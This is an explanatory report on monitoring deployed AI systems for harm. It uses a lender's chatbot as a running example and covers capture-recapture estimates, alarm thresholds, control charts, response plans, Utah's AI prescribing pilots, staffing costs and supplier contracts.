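
Complaints covered 12 of the 40 bad conversations found in the review, or 30%. If the 60 conversations covered by complaints are also 30% of all bad conversations, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200. The two searches found 88 different conversations (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 140 to 300 for the total.

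The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a conversation found by one is no more or less likely to turn up in the other. This is often false, because an obvious error is more likely both to annoy a customer and to catch the judge's attention. Suppose there really are 200 bad conversations, half with obvious errors and half with subtle ones:

| | Number | Found by complaints | Found by review | Expected in both |
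|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 50 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 18 |

The estimate is now 60 × 40 / 18, or about 133, which is a third too low. If reviewers instead skip conversations that the complaints team is already handling, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. The lender can reduce the first problem by estimating obvious and subtle errors separately, and prevent the second by keeping the list of complaints from the reviewers until they finish.

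### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is unusual in publishing both its incidents and the distance its cars have driven. It reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance.

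The human figure took more work to produce than the figure for Waymo's cars. The company started with police records and official mileage from the counties where it operates, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then adjusted for an NHTSA estimate that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about three quarters instead of 82%. In both figures, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver counts as one against Waymo's mileage.

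The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it has less freedom than most authors of their own safety figures. It must report its crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate gaps, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made their own comparison by reading the crash descriptions:

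| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes counted for Waymo | All that it reported | Those a reasonable person might report to the police |
| Adjustment for unreported human crashes | Yes | No |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
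| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human rate in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

Different methods agree closely on the overall reduction, which is good evidence that the cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes. The figures for individual cities are much less certain. The two human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five, partly because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without giving more weight to busy districts. When they counted all police-reportable crashes, with or without injuries, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes.

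Both analyses rely on mileage figures supplied by Waymo, and no national rule requires the company to report them. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to produce the whole gap in its own figures, so the comparison is the more important source of uncertainty.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace ordinary traffic. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis in place of taxis would want to compare them with professional drivers, but Waymo says nobody publishes the necessary data. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models.

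Some of the reduction may also come from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by the same 82%. That count doesn't depend on anyone being inside its car.

The rate leaves out freeways, and crashes a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone. It does not adjust for the time of day. It includes deaths but doesn't separate them out, because there are too few miles to measure a death rate well. At the human rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crash involvements.

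The overall figure also pools every version of the software, so a bad update may barely change it. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the latest 10 million miles, the overall figure would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69. To detect a bad update, a company has to look at recent miles separately, which gives a less precise estimate because there are fewer crashes to count.

The lender could make a similar comparison by having people grade its telephone staff's answers using the same rules as for the assistant's. It would need to compare answers to similar questions, since customers may take their harder problems to a person.

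### Public incident databases

Most AI companies do not publish data comparable to Waymo's, and existing laws require only some of them to report serious incidents to authorities. Researchers therefore rely on public databases. The database sizes below come from Mengesha and colleagues.

| | Source of entries | Size | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from the public and experts, largely based on news reports | 1,460 incidents | Keeps the underlying reports for each incident |
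| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | News media worldwide | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Counts potential dangers separately |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | No separate collection | Uses language models to grade severity and classify causes and risks |

The MIT tracker reclassifies reports from another database, so a trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed. The tracker's classifications are also still experimental. In MIT's test of eight language models, four did worse than chance at assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model matched the human reviewers, but the researchers tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions.

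A deeper weakness of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor is that both depend on the news. An incident that interests journalists is likely to appear in both, so the overlap method would underestimate how many incidents both had missed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study's sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, which may reflect its fame and number of users as much as its safety. Coverage also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, public interest in AI raises the count, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

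A single entry in an incident database can cover one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nine of the 12 described individual cases or safety tests. The other three were broad accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the apparent increase in cases therefore came from how these three entries described the problem.

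The lender can still search these databases for failures at other lenders and add any that it missed to its own list of harms. It should not use them to estimate how often those failures happen.

### Harm spread over many people

Suppose the assistant tends to suggest longer repayment periods, and 10,000 customers each pay an extra $15 in interest as a result. The total is $150,000, but no customer has lost enough to complain, and most don't know they have lost anything. Each conversation might also pass review, because a longer loan is a reasonable suggestion for some people. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares many customers.

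Other harms build up too slowly to produce an event that anyone can report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists emotional dependence and subtle persuasion among the gradual harms that incident databases probably undercount. All its evidence came through journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies rather than directly from children.

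A survey can reach people who never complain. The lender could ask 400 randomly chosen customers what their loan will cost in total, then compare their answers with their contracts. If all 400 replied, the survey would estimate the share of customers who are wrong to within about five percentage points. If many didn't reply, the lender should compare their missed payments with those of the customers who did, since customers in financial trouble may be less likely to reply.

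In a field study, researchers watch people use the system in ordinary conditions. They might find that customers read the monthly payment and ignore the total, which would explain why a longer loan looks attractive. Field studies usually involve few people, who may behave more carefully because someone is watching. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on running these studies.

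Neither method shows what would have happened without the AI system. That requires a comparison group, like the people without a chatbot in the study by Bean and colleagues. Before offering the assistant to everyone, the lender could give it to a random half of its customers and compare total interest and missed payments after a year. If it can't assign customers at random, it could introduce the assistant in some regions first and compare how outcomes change there and elsewhere, though a local factory closure could distort the result.

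Detecting a small effect requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed payments from 5% to 6%, the lender would need about 8,000 customers in each group. For a rise half as large, it would need nearly four times as many.

Some effects are invisible to any single organisation. If five lenders buy similar scoring models, all five may wrongly refuse the same applicant, but each lender sees only its own refusal. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect and connect data on how people use AI, on incidents and on wider effects. A regulator that matched applications across the five lenders could count the applicants whom all five refused and check whether that number rose after the lenders began using the models.

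## Setting alarm levels and acting on them

An organisation sets a threshold by starting from a baseline, which is an indicator's average and variation while the system is working normally.

Each day, the lender compares chat logs with account records. About 667 conversations include a payment date, and the assistant normally gets the date wrong in 2% of them, or about 13. The daily error count has a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of about 3.6, so 17 errors in a day would be unremarkable.

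The lender could take its baseline from two months of records, leaving out days with known faults. Sixty days would give the average to within about one error a day, while a week could be wrong by nearly three. Real counts often vary more than chance would predict, so the lender should use the spread it observes. For example, customers may ask harder questions when payments fall due.

The lender should then keep the baseline unchanged unless someone records a reason for changing it. If it recalculated the baseline every month, an error rate that grew by 5% a month would go from 2% to 3.6% in a year without ever looking unusual. A baseline describes normal performance, which may not be good enough, so the lender also needs a fixed limit.

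### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an unusual reading reflects a real fault, F the loss from investigating a false alarm and M the loss from ignoring a real fault. Investigating has a lower average loss than ignoring the reading when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or when p is greater than F/(F + M).

Suppose a false alarm costs $400 in staff time. A fault that doubles the error rate to 4% adds about 13 wrong dates a day. If a quarter of those lead to a late fee, and each fee costs $90 including the complaint, the fault costs about $300 a day, or $9,000 if nobody notices for a month. The lender should therefore investigate any reading with more than a 4% chance of indicating a real fault (400/9,400). When faults are expensive, a well-chosen threshold may produce mostly false alarms.

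To turn this into a number of errors, the lender can compare the yearly cost of several thresholds. This table assumes two such faults a year and counts the cost of each day a fault continues after the first:

| Alarm at this many errors in a day | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the fault each day | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11 | 89% | $4,410 | $70 | $4,480 |
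| 23 | 3.4 | 79% | $1,370 | $160 | $1,530 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 66% | $370 | $310 | $680 |
| 26 | 0.4 | 58% | $180 | $430 | $610 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 28% | $10 | $1,530 | $1,540 |

The cheapest threshold is 26, or 23 if the fault costs ten times as much per day. The costs are guesses, but they don't have to be precise, because thresholds of 25 and 26 have almost the same total cost. The lender can skip the calculation for some harms, such as a leak of a customer's records, where one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a response.

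### Control charts and cumulative sums

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, devised the control chart in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The lender would use it as follows:

1. Calculate the baseline average (13.3 errors a day) and standard deviation (3.6).
2. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below the average, at about 24.2 and 2.5.
3. Plot each day's count.
4. Investigate any count outside the limits, meaning 25 or more, or 2 or fewer. A very low count may mean that the software comparing dates has stopped working.

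The chart treats each day separately, so it is good at catching sudden faults but poor at catching small ones. If the error rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, the count would reach 25 on only about 3% of days.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

1. Choose the smallest lasting change worth catching, such as a rise to 2.5%, or 16.7 errors a day.
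2. Choose an allowance about halfway between that and the baseline, here 15.
3. Start a running total at zero. Each day, add the number of errors and subtract 15. If the result is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Investigate when the total reaches 18.

In this example the cumulative sum raises an alarm on the eighth day, although no single day comes close to the control chart's limit:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
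|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 17 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Running total | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 17 | 20 |

With these settings, each chart gives a false alarm roughly once every 400 days, but their speeds differ:

| Change in the error rate | Average time to alarm, control chart | Average time to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles suddenly to 4% | 1.5 days | 2 days |
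| Rises to 2.5% and stays there | 31 days | 10 days |

The lender should run both charts on its most important indicators and accept about twice as many false alarms. Researchers have tried these methods on medical AI. Dolin and colleagues cite one study that used cumulative sums to track input drift and another that applied control methods to radiology data.

The cumulative sum resembles the running score that the lender used for missed first payments, except that it never falls below its starting point, so a good year can't delay the alarm if a bad month follows. However, it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

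### Too many alarms

Suppose the lender checks 40 indicators every day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Over a year there would be about 146 false alarms (40 × 0.01 × 365). If the lender also had six real faults and caught them all, about 4% of its alarms would be real.

Indicators often move together. One broken data feed could set off ten alarms at once, which would concentrate the false alarms on fewer days without changing their yearly total.

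The lender can reduce the interruptions in several ways, each of which slows down the discovery of some faults. The delays below assume that every indicator behaves like the one for payment dates and that a fault doubles its error rate:

| Arrangement | False alarms a year that interrupt someone | Average time to catch the fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 indicators, 1% each | 146 | 1.3 days | Staff may stop paying attention |
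| 10 indicators, 1% each | 37 | 1.3 days | Faults in the other 30 wait for a monthly review |
| 40 indicators, alarm only after two bad days in a row | 1 or 2 | 2.9 days | Every fault runs for at least two days |
| 40 indicators, urgent alarm at 0.1%, the rest in a weekly summary | 15 | 1.7 days | Milder faults can wait a week |

Waiting for a second bad day before raising an alarm works well for small harms, such as a mistaken $40 late fee, but is too slow for a data leak. It also doesn't filter out false alarms that last more than a day, such as those caused by unusual customer questions over a holiday weekend. Graded alerts are probably the best default, provided someone reads the weekly summary.

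Much of the evidence on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, comes from medicine. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. More direct evidence comes from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in an appointment. Patients who generate many reminders may also be harder to treat, which could explain part of the fall.

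The lender should record what staff do after each alarm. If staff have dismissed the last thirty alarms from one indicator, someone should check whether the dismissals were right, then change the threshold or retrain them.

### A response plan

Responses to an alarm range from correcting one answer to redesigning the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it creates an illusion of human control. The paper also distinguishes correcting single outputs from the longer work of finding patterns and retraining a system. An employee who corrects thirty dates by hand helps thirty customers but doesn't stop the assistant from making the same mistakes again.

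The lender's plan for an urgent alarm about payment dates might be:

| Decision | The lender's written answer |
|---|---|
| Who is told | The head of customer service and the engineer on call, plus the head of compliance if customers may have lost money |
| How fast | Within 15 minutes, with a named deputy if nobody replies in another 15 |
| Who may restrict or switch off the assistant | The head of customer service, the engineer or the deputy, without asking anyone else |
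| What replaces it | Fixed text that links to the customer's account page, and telephone staff if the whole assistant is off |
| What evidence to keep | Chat logs, account records, the model version and the standing instructions, all copied before anyone changes them |
| What must be shown before restart | A known cause, a fix and a passed test, with approval from the head of compliance |

One person can switch the assistant off, but restarting it requires a second person who did not build the fix. The rule for restarting is stricter because a premature restart can repeat the harm, while an unnecessary shutdown only interrupts service for a few hours.

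Suppose the software counts 31 wrong dates for Monday and sends the alarm at 8:00 on Tuesday. The engineer opens ten of the conversations and confirms that the account records are right and the assistant is wrong. At 8:25 the head of customer service replaces all answers about payment dates with the fixed text, and the assistant continues to answer other questions.

The engineer copies the logs and finds that 24 of the 31 customers had recently moved their payment date. On Sunday night, the AI company had released a new version of its model, which was reading the original date in the contract. Staff send all 31 customers the correct date and promise to refund any late fee. Without the message, about eight of them would probably have paid a late fee.

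After the AI company supplies a fix, the engineer tests the assistant on 1,000 saved questions and allows at most 28 errors. An assistant back at its usual 2% error rate would pass about 97% of the time, and one still at 4% would pass about 3% of the time. Since few of those questions involve a moved payment date, the engineer also runs 200 that do. The head of compliance then approves restarting the assistant for a tenth of conversations, and two days later for the rest.

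Replacing the scoring model would be much harder. If a loan officer needs 30 minutes for each application, 10,000 applications a month would require 5,000 hours, the work of about 31 full-time employees. A lender without those people would have to take fewer applications or use simpler rules it had already tested. If it has planned neither, its managers will be reluctant to switch the model off even when they should.

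### How often to check

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. A sensible choice depends on how fast harm builds up, data arrive and people can respond. If the lender checked payment dates once a week, a fault would run for three and a half days on average before the next check and cost about $1,050. Hourly checks would help little with ordinary faults, because the assistant makes only about one error every two hours. Defaults appear so slowly that a monthly check is enough.

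Some events should trigger an extra review whatever the schedule, including:

- a supplier's update to the model
- a change in the assistant's standing instructions or permissions
- a new product, region or group of customers
- a sudden change in the economy
- a serious incident at another company that uses the same system

Before a supplier's update, the lender should run a few hundred saved questions on both the old and new versions, if it has access to both. After the update, it could lower the alarm level for payment dates from 26 errors to 23 for two weeks, because a fault is more likely just after a change and even an ordinary-looking rise deserves more suspicion then. The lender can also run the saved questions every night to catch changes that the supplier didn't announce.

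### Utah's acne pilot

Human review can also follow a schedule. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

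Accounts of the numbers differ slightly. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions instead of patients, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports about 500 additional patients in the second stage.

If the reviewers recognise every unsafe prescription, these are the chances that they will see at least one:

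| Share of prescriptions that are unsafe | In 100 reviews | In 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% |

The first stage can therefore detect a system that is often wrong, but it will probably miss a fault that affects one patient in 500. It protects smaller groups much less. If 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the reviewers find no errors among them, the true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests could have revealed rarer faults if the cases resembled real patients and someone checked the answers carefully.

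The state's general rules for pilots of this kind are stricter than those described in the press. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after the physicians and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops". Hard stops are rules that block certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18, or refer them to a person.

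"Hundreds of cases" is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients, and the difference matters. In 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would still reach 95% nearly three times in ten, while one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fall short nearly four times in ten. The requirement for no missed hard stops may also be weak. If only five patients should have triggered a hard stop and the system caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases.

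Agreement also depends on who reviews the AI's recommendations. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals in the first five months, or 97% after counting a second reviewer's opinion. The system would fail a 95% test on the first figure and pass on the second. The state also looked at how serious the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the company had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk".

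None of these reviews can show at the time of prescribing whether the treatment will work or irritate the patient's skin. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients are better suited to finding this out. A physician who sees only the same photographs as the AI may make the same mistake.

In the last stage, the state's general rules require monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. Suppose an update to the software makes 2% of prescriptions unsafe. If Nolla issues 200 a month, physicians will check 20 and have a 67% chance of finding none of the unsafe ones. If it issues 2,000, they will check 200, and that chance falls to 2%. A small service therefore needs a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage. Physicians would find problems sooner by sampling weekly, but they wouldn't find more of them unless they checked more prescriptions in total.

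Other Utah pilots have longer early stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 psychiatric renewals by the company Legion before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Agreement must exceed 98% in the first stage and 99% in the second. The state has also tightened the Doctronic pilot, which now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. This prevents a good record on common drugs from hiding a poor one on rare drugs. There is a reasonable argument for fewer reviews of Nolla's system, because topical acne treatments are less dangerous than many of the drugs in those pilots. But the system also decides whether to start a treatment, which the state considers a greater clinical responsibility than renewing one.

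In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answer addressed only the pilot's first stage. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen objected to the later stages, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

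Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, pause all autonomous prescribing and return to full human review. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol. The pilot should also return to full review after an update to the AI model, because the first 100 approvals are evidence only about the version those patients used.

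## The cost, staff, supplier and privacy problems of continuous monitoring

Reviewing prescriptions in Utah takes physicians' time. Monitoring anywhere depends on staff, money and records, and another company may hold the records. Rao and colleagues sorted the obstacles that apply to every kind of monitoring into five groups:

| Barrier | What practitioners and researchers described | How the lender might meet it |
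|---|---|---|
| No trusted standards | No agreed methods, and no easy way to find vetted tools | Two drift tools disagree about the same data, and nobody can say which is right |
| Poor visibility | Deployers cannot inspect models, and companies seldom share incidents | The AI company has seen the same fault at another customer but does not mention it |
| Rapid change | Suppliers add features faster than customers can plan to monitor them | The assistant starts accepting uploaded documents, which no check covers |
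| Weak incentives | Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies gain little by reporting incidents | A manager whose bonus depends on launch dates cuts the monitoring budget |
| Scarce resources | Monitoring is expensive, and qualified people are hard to hire | The only engineer who understands the logs leaves |

Like the rest of the NIST report, this list shows which problems practitioners recognise, not how common they are.

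Other research supports some of the complaints. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Software now does much of the detection, but people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. A lender that buys a monitoring tool will still need staff to deal with the problems it finds.

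For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists. Most knew that medical models get worse over time, but few of their institutions had organised regular monitoring. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that institutions' ignorance of such problems is partly strategic, because they are not always liable for harms they can claim not to have known about. That motive is hard to establish from 21 interviews. Their simpler explanation, that institutions reward people for launching systems and undervalue the work of maintaining them, would account for the same neglect.

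### A staffing budget for the lender

Suppose an employee needs five minutes to read a conversation beside the customer's account record. Reading a random 0.5% of the lender's 200,000 monthly conversations would take about 83 hours, or roughly half of one full-time job. The whole monthly budget might be:

| Task | Amount | Time for each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read random conversations | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 83 |
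| Have a second person grade some of them | 100 | 5 minutes | 8 |
| Read conversations flagged by an AI judge | 500 | 5 minutes | 42 |
| Check income readings from payslips | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| Telephone customers | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Investigate alarms | 2 | 10 hours | 20 |
| Maintain logs, filters and dashboards | Half of one engineer's time | | 80 |
| Total | | | 258 |

That is about 1.6 full-time jobs. At an average of $40 an hour, the work would cost $10,300 a month, or $124,000 a year. The AI judge saves less labour than it seems to, because people still have to read the conversations it flags. If it flagged 4% of conversations, reading all 8,000 flagged conversations would take 667 hours, so the budget would cover only a sample.

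Faults in payment dates would not justify this spending, because two a year, each unnoticed for a month, would cost about $18,000. But the lender also estimated that it would lose an average of $4 million a year from leaks of financial records, and monitoring would pay for itself if it reduced this loss by just over 3%.

The five-minute estimate could easily be wrong. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, introduced software that drafts doctors' notes from recordings of appointments. Professional coders spent 598 hours checking whether the notes supported the recorded diagnoses. If all that time went on the 797 appointments in the published review, each took 45 minutes on average. At that rate, checking the lender's 1,000 random conversations would take 750 hours.

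The reading at UW Health did find a serious fault. The hospital had simplified its note template when it introduced the software, and coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. An automatic system also tracked time spent on notes, work outside normal hours and use of the software. All three measures got worse in the weeks when the fault surfaced, but by amounts that chance could explain, so the system alone might not have raised an alarm. After the hospital redesigned the template and trained staff, accuracy rose to 80%.

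UW Health decided it could not sustain manual review for a larger group of doctors, so it built an AI coder. The AI coder's compliance scores closely matched the pattern of the human coders' scores, with a correlation of 0.97, but it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes they found. That makes it more useful for following a trend than for checking a particular note. Some of the research team work for the company that makes the note-writing software.

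Few organisations publish comparable costs. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Stanford Health Care needed 115 hours of work over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. *FLARE* (2026) models the cost of hosting and maintaining one hospital AI tool at about 188,000 Canadian dollars a year. Roughly half pays for one engineer and half for computing, which the tool would need even if nobody monitored it. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs and 28% the cost of introducing the system.

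### What targeted sampling saves

Reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a given harm to show that it affects fewer than one in 10,000. This would take 2,500 hours, the work of about 16 people for a month, and cost $100,000. Reading only 1,000 a month would take two and a half years, and each update to the assistant would make the earlier readings weaker evidence about the current version.

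Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the work. Suppose the lender wants to know how often the assistant tells customers in arrears to stop paying, and 10,000 conversations a month mention missed payments. If staff spend 125 hours reading 1,500 of these and find no such advice, the upper limit is 0.2% of 10,000, or 20 conversations a month, the same as before.

The saving depends on the harm never occurring in the other 190,000 conversations, including any about missed payments that the lender's filter overlooked. If the lender read 500 of these and found no harm, the 190,000 could still include more than 1,000 cases a month, so the lender can't cheaply confirm that the harm is absent.

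Targeting also distorts the overall rate unless the lender corrects for it. Suppose staff read 500 conversations about missed payments and 500 others, looking for any answer that breaks the lender's written rules:

| | Missed payments | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Conversations read | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Bad answers found | 25 | 1 | 26 |
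| Share of those read | 5% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Estimated bad answers a month | 500 | 380 | 880 |

The true rate is probably near 880 out of 200,000, or 0.44%, so the uncorrected 2.6% is about six times too high. The corrected figure is still very uncertain because a single bad answer stands for 380 others. The number of bad answers among the other conversations could be from about 10 to 2,100. But reviewing a purely random sample for the same 83 hours would have given the engineers only four or five bad answers to learn from, instead of 26.

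### What suppliers and customers can't see

The lender can't examine the training data or internal tests of the assistant it bought, and the AI company can't see the lender's account records. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report back to them.

Either the supplier or the customer can cause a fault that the other doesn't expect. Anthropic made the changes to Claude Code as the supplier, while UW Health changed the template as the customer. If the lender lets borrowers skip their December payment but doesn't update the assistant's instructions, the assistant will give wrong dates even though the AI company has changed nothing.

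*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a set of interviews with 16 radiologists, found general support for sharing responsibility between suppliers and hospitals. One radiologist objected to leaving suppliers "to mark their own homework". Two thought suppliers should compensate hospitals for feedback, perhaps with a discount, because giving it takes experts' time and improves a private company's product.

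Shared responsibility can leave each side waiting for the other, so the lender should settle the details before it signs:

| Contract term | What the lender should ask for |
|---|---|
| Logs | The text, time, model version and actions for every conversation, delivered daily in a searchable form |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' warning of changes to the model or its safety filters, and same-day notice of urgent security fixes |
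| Fixed versions | The right to keep a version for six months and test its replacement alongside it |
| Audit rights | Permission for the lender, or an auditor it chooses, to test the system, examine relevant records and report the results |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of any serious fault, including the same fault at other customers |
| Use of data | Limits on how long the AI company keeps conversations and what it may do with them |
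| Leaving | Export of all logs, deletion of the supplier's copies and help during the move to another system |

A fixed version of an AI system may lack recent improvements, and the supplier will eventually retire it. Thirty days' notice of a change helps only if the lender tests the new version. A small customer may be unable to change a large AI company's standard contract, but it can compare suppliers' terms before buying and avoid using a system for important decisions if the supplier offers neither logs nor notice of changes.

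The terms for ending the use of an AI system matter even if the system works. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that introduced an information chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025. Departments had to update its content on top of their existing work, while the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support. Few people used the chatbot, and it overlapped with other systems. It was the only direct case of permanent withdrawal that Wang and Wang found for this kind of hospital AI. Nobody had measured the cost of withdrawing it.

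### Scattered logs

Even with a good contract, the lender's evidence about an incident will be in several places. The AI company holds the chat and the model version, the lender's own database holds the payment date, another system records the late fee, and the complaint may be in an email. If these systems identify the customer differently or their clocks don't match, an engineer could spend days reconstructing what happened. The lender can avoid this by attaching the same reference number to every record of a conversation and using one time standard in every system.

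The lender should also mark AI-written records when it creates them. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined two general-purpose chatbots that VA staff could use for clinical work. VA leaders had compared them to search engines and emphasised users' own responsibility. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the output. FedScoop reports that the VA also had no way to identify records created with AI and check them later for safety problems.

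The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reports for any mention of AI and found none, according to *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a post about the review on the blog Bureaucracy Times. The reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year but had no category for AI, so staff could have reported an error in a chatbot's note without recording that a chatbot wrote it. The absence of reports mentioning AI is therefore almost no evidence of safety. VA aims to fix the problems by April 2027.

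*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes software that gave clinicians at Penda Health's Nairobi clinics red, yellow or green ratings of their decisions. Penda's clinical leaders could see the inputs, ratings and final patient records for more than 8,000 model calls a day. The software also rated the decisions of a comparison group of clinicians, who did not see the ratings.

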